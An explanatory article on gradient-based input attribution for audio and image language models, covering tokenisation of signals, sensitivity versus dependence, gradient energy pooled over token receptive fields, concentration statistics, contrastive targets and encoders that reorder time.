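# Gradient attribution over input tokens in multimodal models: how it works and how reliable it is

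## Signals, tokens and the question attribution asks

Multimodal language models accept sound or images along with text and answer in text. Attribution scores each part of the input, such as a half-second of a recording or a corner of a photograph, by how much it matters to a chosen output. Gradient attribution gets these scores from derivatives. It calculates how fast an output number, such as the log-probability of a word in the answer, changes as each input value changes, then adds up the results over regions a person can identify. One version, token-aligned gradient energy, sums the squared derivatives over the stretch of signal corresponding to each input token.

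Gradient attribution is quick to compute and needs no extra training. Interpreting the scores is harder because it depends on how the model turns a signal into tokens and on what it means for a token to matter.

### From a spoken question to an answer

Suppose someone asks Voxtral, an open-weights audio chat model from Mistral AI, "Which river flows through Vienna?" in a four-second recording. Most of the numbers below come from the model's technical paper, *Voxtral* (2025).

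The recording starts as a waveform, a list of 16,000 readings per second, or 64,000 for the question. A fixed formula converts it into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's power in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 160 readings, or ten milliseconds. Voxtral takes this step and its encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser. *Au-M-ol* (2026), which describes a medical audio model with an earlier Whisper encoder, reports that each column in Whisper's preprocessing summarises a window of 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring columns overlap. The question fills 400 columns, but Voxtral pads every recording to a multiple of 30 seconds, so the grid has 3,000 columns, 87% of them padding. Its developers tried training without the padding, found that the word error rate on French was 0.5% worse, and kept the padding.

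The signal then goes through the front end, a few convolutional layers that halve the number of time steps and leave one vector for every 20 milliseconds, 1,500 in all. The encoder passes these vectors through layers of self-attention, where each vector takes in information from all the others, so a vector's position no longer determines which sounds it carries information about. At fifty vectors per second, long recordings would require a lot of computation from the language model, so an adapter cuts the rate by a factor of four. That leaves 375 signal tokens, of which 50 line up with the question. The developers tested several rates and suspect that at 12.5 per second an audio token holds about as much information as a text token.

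The signal tokens then enter the input sequence of an ordinary language model, beside any text tokens. Voxtral needs no written prompt here because its training included recordings of spoken questions paired with written answers. The language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. If the answer is correct, the resulting text is "The Danube".

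Most audio language models share this layout of encoder, projection and language model, and *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) notes that the encoder is typically from Whisper. From the same 1,500 encoder vectors, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio produce 750 tokens by averaging neighbouring pairs, while LLaMA-Omni2 produces 300 by joining vectors in groups of five, according to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026). Successive tokens are therefore 40 milliseconds apart in the first two models and 100 in the third, which sets the time resolution of a map with one score per token. The model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) has no such encoder and sends spectrogram features through a single linear layer into the language model.

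The front end processes images in a similar way. It cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each into a vector. An encoder then mixes the vectors, and a projection fits them to the language model. Image tokens, prompt tokens and generated tokens form one sequence in which each position draws only on earlier ones. *GLIMPSE* (2025) assumes this arrangement for its attribution method. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a picture of a police officer is divided into 176 patches.

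### What a gradient measures

Attribution needs a single number to explain, the target score. Write it $S(x)$, where $x$ stands for all the input values together, here the 384,000 cells of the padded spectrogram. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input value. Each slope $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the target score changes as $x_i$ changes while everything else stays put. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

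$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

If the slope at one cell is 0.2, raising that cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. The formula is not guaranteed to be accurate for a large $\delta$, such as replacing a second of speech with silence.

Backpropagation computes all 384,000 slopes in one backward pass, which avoids having to estimate them by nudging each cell in turn and rerunning the model 384,000 times. The model first runs forward once and stores its intermediate values. Backpropagation then works back through the network from the target score to the input, multiplying by the local slope of each operation and adding wherever paths meet. Training uses the same procedure to find slopes for the model's weights, while attribution uses it to find slopes at the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The survey *Automatic differentiation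 in machine learning* (2015) reports that this typically takes two to three times as long as evaluating the function, however many inputs there are. The drawback is memory use, which in the worst case grows with the number of operations in the forward pass.

This economy holds for one target score at a time, and an answer has many tokens. To get a well-defined score for each, researchers use teacher forcing: they choose an answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in advance, feed it to the model, and record the probability of each token given the input and the *chosen* earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written by itself. The log-probability of the whole answer is then a sum,

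$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and any term, or the total, can serve as the target score. The chosen answer may be the model's own output, a correct transcript, or a wrong answer that someone wants to investigate. Fixing it keeps comparisons honest. If silencing part of the recording made the model write a different sentence, there would be no common quantity to compare before and after. Yuan and colleagues generate one response per image and question, reasoning included, and hold it fixed for every attribution method they test.

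Computing a separate attribution map for each answer token requires a backward pass per token. *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2026) reports timings for this on Phi-4-multimodal, a language model with speech input. The forward pass took 26 milliseconds per second of audio, and the backward passes took 216 milliseconds even when batched.

Teacher forcing also means that the gradient for an output token reflects only what the input adds at that step, given the tokens before it. Suppose the vocabulary splits "Danube" into "Dan" and "ube". With "The Dan" already in place, "ube" is close to certain whatever the recording contains, and its gradient at the audio may be tiny. That would correctly reflect how little the recording adds at that step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) found something similar in text. In *Visualizing and Understanding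 Neural Models in NLP*, they took gradients in a network that had to reproduce its input sentence, and found that the influence of the input faded as the output grew. By the time the network reached "boring", the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", weighed more than "boring" in the input.

Gradient maps come from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated a class score with respect to every pixel, kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels, and called the result a saliency map. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. They also turned the maps into object outlines and entered a localisation contest. Their error was 46.4% without any training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had such training. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional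 Networks* (2013) used a more direct method, covering parts of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed. Li and colleagues applied saliency to text, using word vectors in place of pixels. Later methods for multimodal models often combine gradients with other signals. GLIMPSE, for example, weights attention by gradients, while *OmniTrace* (2026) uses attention alone and traces answers back to audio, video and text together.

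### Three things "matters" can mean

The core question of input attribution is which parts of the input were most important for the output, according to *Week 7*, Bau Lab's teaching notes on interpretability. "Important" can refer to at least three quantities.

*Sensitivity* is how much the target score changes when part of the input changes very slightly. *Contribution* is that part's share of the difference between the score on the actual input and the score on a baseline input that represents missing information, such as silence or a black image. *Dependence* is how much removing or replacing the part changes the score.

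Suppose a model has two inputs, $a = 2$ and $b = 12$, and computes the score $S = 3a + b = 18$. The baseline is zero for both inputs, and removing an input means setting it to zero.

| | $a = 2$ | $b = 12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution | 6 | 12 |
| Dependence | 6 | 12 |

Sensitivity ranks $a$ first, while the other two rank $b$ first and agree with each other exactly. Even in a model this simple, a gradient can rank the inputs in the wrong order for someone who wants to know where the score came from. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an investor who has \$100,000 in a fund that multiplies it by 1.05 and \$1,000 in one that multiplies it by 10. The second fund has the larger slope, so her next dollar should go there, but \$105,000 of her final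 \$115,000 came from the first.

In a linear model, multiplying each slope by the input value gives both contribution and dependence. In a nonlinear model, sensitivity, contribution and dependence can all differ. Let $S = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so $S = 6$. The sensitivities to $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 2. Setting either input to zero reduces the score to zero, so the dependence is 6 for each. Contributions must add up to 6, and an even split gives 3 each. None of these is the single correct measure of $a$'s importance, because the score comes from the two inputs jointly. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version. They compare four gradient-based methods with the removal of one input at a time, and show that the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, since one number per input is not enough to describe interactions.

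How much the three differ in practice depends on the model. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, Ancona and colleagues found all five methods practically equivalent, because each word acted on the output almost independently. By contrast, a simple recurrent network studied by Li and colleagues labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet the gradients were large only in the second clause. The same network labelled "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so the negative label must have depended on the first clause, where the gradients were small.

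Dependence seems to be the quantity we want, and it is the one an experimenter can check. But the experimenter has to choose what to remove, how much to remove at once, and what to put in its place. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, different sizes of square gave different maps, and the main subject stood out only under the larger ones. Measuring dependence can also take many evaluations. *TRACE* (2026), a study of current audio language models, measures the effect of removing half-second windows in various combinations, and its standard setting uses 200 evaluations to score the 20 windows of a ten-second clip. A gradient, by contrast, scores every spectrogram cell in one backward pass. The main question about gradient attribution is therefore whether sensitivity can stand in for dependence, which takes much more computation to measure.

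### Faithful and plausible maps

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two. They illustrate the problem with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, although the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer.

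They conclude that human judgement of a map measures only its plausibility, as does comparison with human-supplied labels, because both assume what the model *should* use. For example, if the model completed "Danube" from the text before "ube", a correct map for that token would be dim where the speaker says the end of the word, even though a listener would expect it to be bright there. Known answers can still be useful for testing, but only if there is some reason to think that the model had to get its information from the labelled place.

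Someone could also ask the model which seconds of audio its answer relied on, but the reply is more generated text and may not identify what influenced the answer. For all three models in *OmniTrace*, the parts of audio clips that the model cited affected the output less than the parts the attribution method picked out.

Yuan and colleagues define an attribution as faithful when removing its higher-ranked tokens makes the probability of the fixed response fall faster. This definition measures dependence, and it puts gradients at a disadvantage because a map can report every slope correctly and still score badly, as in the $3a + b$ example. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend that researchers ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than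 search for one that is faithful everywhere.

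## Gradient energy and how it is summed over tokens

A gradient has too many slopes to read one by one, so token-aligned gradient energy combines the slopes for each token or image patch into a single number. Each Voxtral signal token lines up with 80 milliseconds of sound, which is eight spectrogram columns of 128 cells, or 1,024 slopes. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaVA-1.5, an image chat model that divides a 336-by-336-pixel picture into a 24-by-24 grid of patches. Each patch has 588 slopes, one for each of the three colour channels in each of its 196 pixels.

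To calculate it, choose a target score $S$ and fix the answer it refers to. Backpropagate to the raw signal to get the slope $g_i = \partial S/\partial x_i$ at every input value, and square each slope. Then, for each token $j$, add up the squares over its receptive field $R_j$, the stretch of signal that can affect the token's vector as it leaves the front end. Dividing by the total over all tokens gives the token's share:

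$$E_j = \sum_{i \in R_j} g_i^2, \qquad s_j = \frac{E_j}{\sum_k E_k}.$$

The receptive fields have to be those of the front end, because after the encoder every token vector can depend on the whole recording. Sums over the encoder's receptive fields would all cover the same samples and give every token the same total.

Gradient energy, as a sum of squares, measures how sensitive the score is to faint noise in one token's stretch of audio. If we add faint, independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each sample in $R_j$, the resulting change in the score has variance $\sigma^2 E_j$, to first order. With an energy of 10 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the change in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The formula does not include how loud the stretch already is.

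### Overlapping tokens

Take a signal of eight samples with these slopes:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, suppose a signal holds 12 units of gradient energy, and three tokens covering samples 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8 have energies of 10, 10 and 2. The token energies add up to 22 because samples 3 to 6, which hold 10 units, each fall under two tokens and are counted twice. Such overlap is normal in audio, where spectrogram windows and convolutions both extend beyond their own time step, but plain image patches do not overlap.

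Each energy is still right for its own token, since noise in samples 1–4 would cause jitter of that size. But the energies are no longer shares of a total. The first two tokens have 20 of the 22 units between them, while the samples they cover have only 11. Their energies are also equal, because both tokens include the steep slope at sample 4.

One remedy is to cut the signal into bins that do not overlap. With bins 1–3, 4–5 and 6–8, the energies are 1, 10 and 1, and the second token's share rises from 45% to 83%. But the result depends heavily on the borders. If the first bin ends at sample 4, the energies become 10, 1 and 1, and the first token has the largest share. Another remedy is to split each shared sample's energy equally between its tokens, which gives 5.5, 5 and 1.5. The gradients are the same in every case, so a map is hard to interpret unless its makers state how they assigned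 samples to tokens.

### Slopes at the signal and slopes at the token

Many studies take the gradient at the token's vector and use its norm as the score. For text, the gradient has to be taken at this vector, because a text token enters the model as an embedding, a vector looked up in a table, and there is no earlier continuous input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists several ways to reduce the gradient to one number per token, including the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm) and the plain mean.

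For sound and images, the norm at the token vector and the energy at the signal can disagree. Let $h_j$ be the vector that the front end computes for token $j$, with components $h_{jk}$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j:\, i \in R_j} \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_{jk}} \, \frac{\partial h_{jk}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The norm at the token vector uses only the slopes $\partial S/\partial h_{jk}$, but the slope at the signal also depends on how strongly the front end responds to each sample. Suppose two tokens have one sample each, with $h_1 = 10x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the score is $S = h_1 + 2h_2$. The slopes at the token vectors are 1 and 2, so the second token ranks higher. At the signal, the slopes are 10 and 2, so the first token has 96% of the energy.

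Overlap causes a separate discrepancy, because the contributions of neighbouring tokens add before squaring. Let $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 + x_3$. If $S = h_1 + h_2$, the slopes at the three samples are 1, 2 and 1, and each token's energy is 5. If $S = h_1 - h_2$, the two contributions to the slope at $x_2$ cancel, and each token's energy is 1. The gradient norm at each token vector is 1 in both cases.

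The gap can widen if we take gradients at the vectors after the encoder, where the language model receives them. A large gradient there shows that the language model is sensitive to the contents of that position, which may have come from another part of the recording. Gradient energy at the raw waveform traces the sensitivity back to the samples themselves, but it can be noisier. With a wav2vec 2.0 model built for aligning speech with text, Zeyer and colleagues placed word boundaries with an average error of 121 milliseconds using gradients at the output of the feature projection, just before the encoder. Gradients at the raw waveform, pooled into the same 20-millisecond steps, gave an average error of 135 milliseconds.

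### What squaring does

Squaring the gradient norms exaggerates the differences between tokens. If four tokens have gradient norms of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first has half of the total norm, but its energy is 9 out of 12, or three quarters of the total. The order of the tokens is unchanged, but anyone who reads the shares as amounts of importance will think the first token matters more when looking at energies than when looking at norms.

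Papers do not always make clear whether they use the gradient's L2 norm or its square, the gradient energy. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) takes the square root to compute a word's L2 score. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) also calls its score an L2 norm but leaves out the root, so its formula gives the gradient energy at the word's embedding.

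The order of the patches can change too if the square root is taken before pooling. Zhang and colleagues take the L2 norm over the colour channels at each pixel and then average these norms over the patch. A patch with pixel norms of 5, 0, 0 and 0 has more energy than one with norms of 2, 2, 2 and 2 (25 against 16), but a lower average (1.25 against 2). Compared with averaging, gradient energy favours patches with one very sensitive pixel over patches that are moderately sensitive all over.

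Squaring also removes the sign, so a token that raises the score looks the same as one that lowers it. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, left the gradient norm out of a user study partly for this reason.

Adding up the slopes without squaring them keeps a sign, but the sum only measures how fast the score changes when every value in the region rises by the same amount. In a waveform, that is a constant offset, which nobody can hear. In a log spectrogram, it is roughly a change in volume. Slopes of 3 and −3 cancel to zero even though the score is sensitive to both values. On speech, Zeyer and colleagues found the signed sum clearly worse than any norm, while the norms barely differed from one another.

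The slope alone does not reliably show whether a token favours or opposes a response. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gets a usable sign from integrated gradients, which average the slopes along a path from a baseline to the input and multiply that average by the change from baseline to input. It then adds up the signed results within each token, so a positive total means that the token favours the preferred response.

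### Measuring concentration

Gradient maps often look sparse, with a few bright tokens and many dark ones. Three statistics measure this sparsity. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the token energies divided by their mean. It is zero when all $n$ tokens have equal energy and $\sqrt{n-1}$ when one token has all of it. The *top-$q$ share* is the sum of the $q$ largest shares of the total energy. The third statistic is the *fewest tokens that hold 90%* of the energy, which we find by adding shares from the largest down.

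Signal processing has a literature on such measures. Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) sets out six properties that a measure of sparsity should have and finds that, among the common ones, only the Gini index has them all. Economists use this index for inequality of wealth. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives the formula, which for energies sorted from smallest to largest is

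$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{E_{(k)}}{\sum_j E_j}\cdot\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}.$$

It ranges from zero, when all tokens have equal energy, to $1 - 1/n$, when one token has all the energy. The statistics for the eight-sample signal are as follows.

| Assignment of samples | Energies | Coefficient of variation | Top token's share | Fewest tokens for 90% | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping fields | 10, 10, 2 | 0.51 | 45% | 2 | 0.24 |
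| Separate bins (1–3, 4–5, 6–8) | 1, 10, 1 | 1.06 | 83% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Shared samples split | 5.5, 5, 1.5 | 0.44 | 46% | 3 | 0.22 |

Changing only how samples are assigned doubles the coefficient of variation and the Gini index, so their values can be compared between two studies only if both assigned samples the same way.

Padding can have an even larger effect. One of Hurley and Rickard's six properties is that adding values close to zero should make a list count as sparser. This is sensible for a general measure, but it causes a problem when the input contains padding. Suppose the energy for the Vienna question were spread evenly over the 50 of its 375 tokens that line up with speech, and the padding had none. The top 10% of tokens would then hold about three quarters of the energy, and the coefficient of variation would be 2.5. The padding alone would make the energy look strongly concentrated.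 Leaving the padding out of the count avoids this.

Concentration statistics do not measure whether the energy falls on the important tokens, because shuffling the energies at random among the tokens would leave the statistics unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that gradients are sometimes high in areas of constant colour, such as blue sky, so they kept the gradient only where a filter detected edges. When they cropped the picture to the region with the most remaining gradient and gave the model the crop alongside the original, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, rose from 47.8% to 51.7%. The gradient evidently contained useful information about location, but some of the improvement may have come from the edge filter, which does not depend on the model. Zeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in audio, where the gradient stays active in silence.

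Shares also leave out the total energy. For a token like "ube" after "The Dan", every slope may be tiny, but the shares still add up to 100%, and the map can look as sharp as one for a token that the audio determined. Reporting the total energy beside the shares would show the difference.

There is some theory linking squared slopes to importance, but it works mainly in one direction. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey results for squared slopes averaged over the whole range of possible inputs. They compare this average, $\nu_i$, with the total Sobol' index $S_i^{\text{tot}}$, which is the share of the output's variance that involves input $i$, alone or in combination with others. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

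$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the output. A small average slope therefore guarantees that an input is unimportant. A large one guarantees little, because the bound can be loose. In one of their test functions it is 3.83 for the most influential input, whose true index is 0.79 and could never exceed 1. They add that the two rankings can be very different in highly nonlinear models.

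A similar bound covers groups of inputs, which is closer to the case of tokens. But a map of one recording uses the slopes at a single point instead of averaging them over many points, and neighbouring audio samples are far from independent, so even the guarantee about small values does not apply to such a map. Low gradient energy over a stretch of one recording suggests that the stretch may not matter, but we would have to remove it to find out.

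*Sparse Tokens Suffice*, a 2026 ICML paper on adversarial audio, reports that most of the gradient signal is in a small number of audio-token regions. However, the gradient of an output that someone wants to induce does not explain the output the model gave.

### Choosing the target score

The simplest target is the log-probability of one output token. Zhang and colleagues use the most probable token at the first position of the answer, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the answer's length. This works well when the answer is a single word, but for an answer like "The Danube" it produces a map only for "The".

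In *The Unheard Alternative*, a study of speech translation, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) point out that the tokens that spell a word can also begin a longer one. The Italian *professore* is also the start of *professoressa*, so multiplying the probabilities of its tokens overstates how likely the model is to write *professore* as a complete word. Their word score therefore also includes the probability that the next token starts a new word or is punctuation.

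For a whole response, the natural target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This takes one backward pass, but it adds the slopes for different tokens before squaring them. If a sample has a slope of 2 for one output token and −2 for another, its energy is zero in the map for the whole response but 4 in each token's separate map. A dark region may therefore have influenced several words in opposite directions. Adding the energies from separate maps avoids this cancellation but requires a backward pass for every token.

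*GBC* (2026), which scores the links between cooperating language-model agents, differentiates the product of the token probabilities instead. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, this multiplies every slope by the response's total probability $p$ and leaves the shares unchanged. But $p$ tends to shrink as responses get longer, so raw energies from responses of different lengths would not be comparable. For a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, $p$ is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

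All of these targets combine everything that made an output likely. Yin and Neubig illustrate the problem with GPT-2, a text model, completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain attributions usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain why the model chose this verb. Their solution is to differentiate the score of the chosen token minus the score of an alternative, which they call the foil:

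$$g^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big),$$

where $q$ is the model's output for the target $y_t$ or the foil $y_f$. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out. With "walking" as the foil, it is "stop". In the spoken question about Vienna, contrasting "Danube" with "Rhine" should in the same way remove whatever supports any river and leave what favours this one.

They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They used rules to identify the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers", and measured how highly each attribution method ranked it. Contrastive versions did better overall in both models, and their advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. Plain versions did not always beat random scores.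 The test assumes that the models relied on the word that determines the correct form, so the results support contrastive attribution only if that assumption holds.

Contrast seems to matter much less when a model has few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared plain and contrastive attributions for text classifiers. With two sentiment labels, the scores correlated above 0.99, probably because evidence for one label is evidence against the other. When the classifier chose among five medical occupations, the two kinds of attribution agreed about equally well with the words people had marked. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a plain map mixes together many more decisions.

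Whether a contrastive explanation works can depend on how the contrast is calculated. Conti and colleagues studied the translation of English speech in which someone says a phrase like "I am curious", which has to become masculine or feminine in the target language. They masked parts of the spectrogram and recorded the change in $p_t - p_f$, the probability of the target form minus that of the foil, the form of the other gender. For translation into French, the resulting maps correlated 0.93 with maps that used no contrast, because the model usually gave the foil such a low probability that subtracting it hardly changed anything. When they used the relative score $p_t/(p_t + p_f)$ instead, the correlation fell to 0.33. Among the cases where the model still produced either form, removing the top 5% of features in the relative-score maps changed more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine.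 The rate for masculine forms levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because the model uses the masculine by default and needs no cue for it.

These experiments used masking, but the same problem arises with gradients. If $p_t = 0.9$ and $p_f = 0.001$, the gradient of $p_t - p_f$ weights the two log-probability gradients 900 to 1, while the gradient of $\log p_t - \log p_f$ weights them equally. Conti and colleagues' relative score is a logistic function of this log-probability difference, so its gradient differs only by a common factor, which cancels in the shares. For gradient energy, a difference of log-probabilities or of logits (the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities) therefore gives the relative contrast directly.

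Nguyen and colleagues apply this to whole responses in text and vision-language models. They take the log-probability of a response they prefer and subtract the log-probability of one they want to discourage. The two responses should differ only in the property being studied. If one is also longer or more formal, the map will include parts of the input that affect length or formality.

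## Which part of the signal a token stands for

Token-aligned gradient energy assumes that the twentieth signal token carries information about the twentieth stretch of the recording. This requires the front end to compute the token from that stretch and the encoder to keep that information in the same token. We can check the front end with arithmetic, but we have to test the encoder empirically, and some encoders move information far from its original position.

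### Receptive fields before and after attention

To find the receptive field of a convolutional front end, start from a single spectrogram column and work through the layers. Let $r$ be the number of columns that a vector depends on and $d$ the distance between neighbouring vectors, measured in columns. Both start at 1. A layer with kernel size $k$ (the number of neighbouring vectors it combines) and stride $s$ (the number of steps it moves each time) changes them to

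$$r' = r + (k-1)\,d, \qquad d' = s\,d.$$

Whisper's front end has two layers, both with a kernel of 3. The first has a stride of 1, which gives $r = 3$ and $d = 1$. The second has a stride of 2, which gives $r = 5$ and $d = 2$. With windows of $W = 25$ milliseconds that start every $H = 10$ milliseconds, five columns span

$$R = W + (r-1)H = 25 + 4 \times 10 = 65 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

The vectors are 20 milliseconds apart and each covers 65 milliseconds of sound, so neighbours overlap by 45 milliseconds. Summing energy over receptive fields therefore counts some samples more than once. A Voxtral signal token combines four of these vectors, so it lines up with 80 milliseconds of sound but draws on eleven columns, which span 125 milliseconds.

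*Stride-k Subsampling* compares Whisper with two other kinds of front end. Phi-4-multimodal has three convolutional layers with a stride of 2. The speech encoders wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM share seven layers that work directly on the waveform, so the same formula applies to samples instead of columns.

| Front end | Distance between vectors | Receptive field | Overlap with the next vector |
|---|---|---|---|
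| Whisper | 20 ms | 65 ms | 45 ms (69%) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 80 ms | 165 ms | 85 ms (52%) |
| wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM | 20 ms | 25 ms | 5 ms (20%) |

Image patches are simpler. LLaVA-1.5 projects its patches with a 14-pixel kernel and a 14-pixel stride, so $r = d = 14$ in each direction and the $(336/14)^2 = 576$ receptive fields cover the image without gaps or overlap.

A single self-attention layer expands the receptive field of a Whisper vector from 65 milliseconds to the full 30-second input, and that of an image patch from 196 pixels to all 112,896. These figures are upper limits, since many of the attention weights may be close to zero, so we have to examine trained models to find out how far information actually travels. *Stride-k Subsampling* cites reports that Whisper's self-attention is concentrated on nearby positions.

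### What neighbouring tokens share

One approach is to measure how similar neighbouring tokens are. *Stride-k Subsampling* does this with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of two sets of vectors. CKA is 1 when the sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Here, the first set contains vectors from random positions in speech recordings, and the second contains the vectors one or more steps later.

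At the output of the convolutions, neighbouring tokens have a similarity of 0.964 in Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, compared with 0.582 in wav2vec 2.0, 0.743 in WavLM and 0.755 in HuBERT. For tokens three steps apart, the similarity is 0.851 in Whisper and only 0.207 to 0.287 in the others. This is roughly what one would expect from the receptive fields, since Whisper vectors three steps apart share 5 milliseconds of sound, while in the other models only adjacent vectors share any.

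Similarity falls off differently at the encoder's output. In Whisper-Large, it drops by 14% over the first step, 11% over the second, and 5%, 1.5% and 0.5% over the next three. Beyond the first few steps, distance has little effect on similarity, which suggests that the encoder spreads shared information over a wider neighbourhood.

We can therefore discard many of these tokens with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers kept only every third token of Whisper-Large's encoder output, the word error rate on LibriTTS, a set of read speech, rose from 4.31% to 4.69%. Keeping only every fourth token raised it to 5.47%. When they discarded tokens before the encoder instead, the error rates were 16.20% and 72.34%, although the encoder then also receives speech that appears three or four times too fast.

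This redundancy makes scores for single tokens misleading. If we remove one token and the answer stays the same, the sound may still have mattered, because the neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information. Scoring groups of tokens is safer.

Words are a natural choice of group. In *SGPA*, Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha (2026) tried this on LFM2-Audio, a 1.5-billion-parameter speech model. They aligned a transcript with the audio, moved the boundaries to nearby moments when the sound was quiet and stable, and merged the pieces into words. They calculated Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a segment over many combinations of the other segments. For 100 short prompts in a synthetic female voice, grouping reduced the number of segments from about 50 to 7 and the average number of model evaluations from 2,552 to 59.

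Grouping also changed how concentrated the attributions looked, with the same model and recordings. The share held by the top 20% of segments rose by 0.86 standard deviations for a male voice and 0.72 for a female voice. The Gini index rose significantly only for the male voice. Part of the rise in the top share comes from rounding. The top 20% of seven segments rounds up to two, which would hold 29% of the total if all segments had equal shares, compared with 20% for ten segments out of fifty.

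The entropy results are harder to interpret. Pozorski and colleagues conclude that grouping spread attribution more evenly, but they report a negative effect on entropy, which would normally mean attribution became less even. They also divide entropy by the square root of the number of segments, which does not make scores comparable across segment counts, since equal shares would score 0.74 with seven segments and 0.55 with fifty.

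### Encoders that reverse time

The clearest failure of alignment comes from speech recognition. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues trained a recogniser on 960 hours of read English in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (2024). Its front end produces a vector every 60 milliseconds, and its encoder has 12 Conformer blocks, which combine self-attention with convolutions. A decoder produces the transcript one word piece at a time. For each piece, it computes cross-attention weights that determine which of the encoder's output vectors it draws on.

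Normally these weights move from the start of the sequence to the end as the transcript progresses. In 12 of 13 training runs with different random seeds, they moved from the end to the start because the encoder had reversed the recording. In two of those runs, the encoder had also shuffled some segments.

The reversal happens in the self-attention of block 10. In a standard Transformer, residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so every position keeps some of its original content. A Conformer block ends with a normalisation step, so no direct residual path runs from the encoder's input to its output. In block 10, the self-attention output had an average norm of about 60, compared with 23 for the content from the residual connection. The block's remaining modules added little, and after normalisation only the reversed order remained.

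Schmitt and colleagues explain how training leads to this. Early in training, the decoder's attention stays on the first few output vectors, probably because padding and silence make them easy to recognise. When the researchers forced attention onto the middle vector instead, the loss after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) changed by only 0.01, which suggests that the content of the first vectors doesn't matter. At this stage the decoder works mostly as a language model, and self-attention gathers a little information from the whole recording into the first vector.

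Around the eighth epoch, the decoder begins to use a second vector, which happens to lie near the end. The first piece of the transcript is the easiest useful content for this vector to hold, so self-attention moves that piece there from the start of the recording. The next piece goes into the position beside it, because the decoder can easily find a neighbouring position. The side towards the start presumably has more room, so the sequence fills up backwards. By about the tenth epoch, the reversal is visible throughout.

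The researchers found several ways to prevent the reversal. One was adding a CTC loss, a common training objective that forces the output to follow the order of the input. Another was fixing the self-attention weights for the first epoch so that each position attended only to itself. Many speech recognisers already use a CTC loss, which may be why the reversal had not attracted attention before. Reversed models also made more errors. The best had an error rate of 6.8% on the harder development set, compared with 5.8% for the same model without the reversal.

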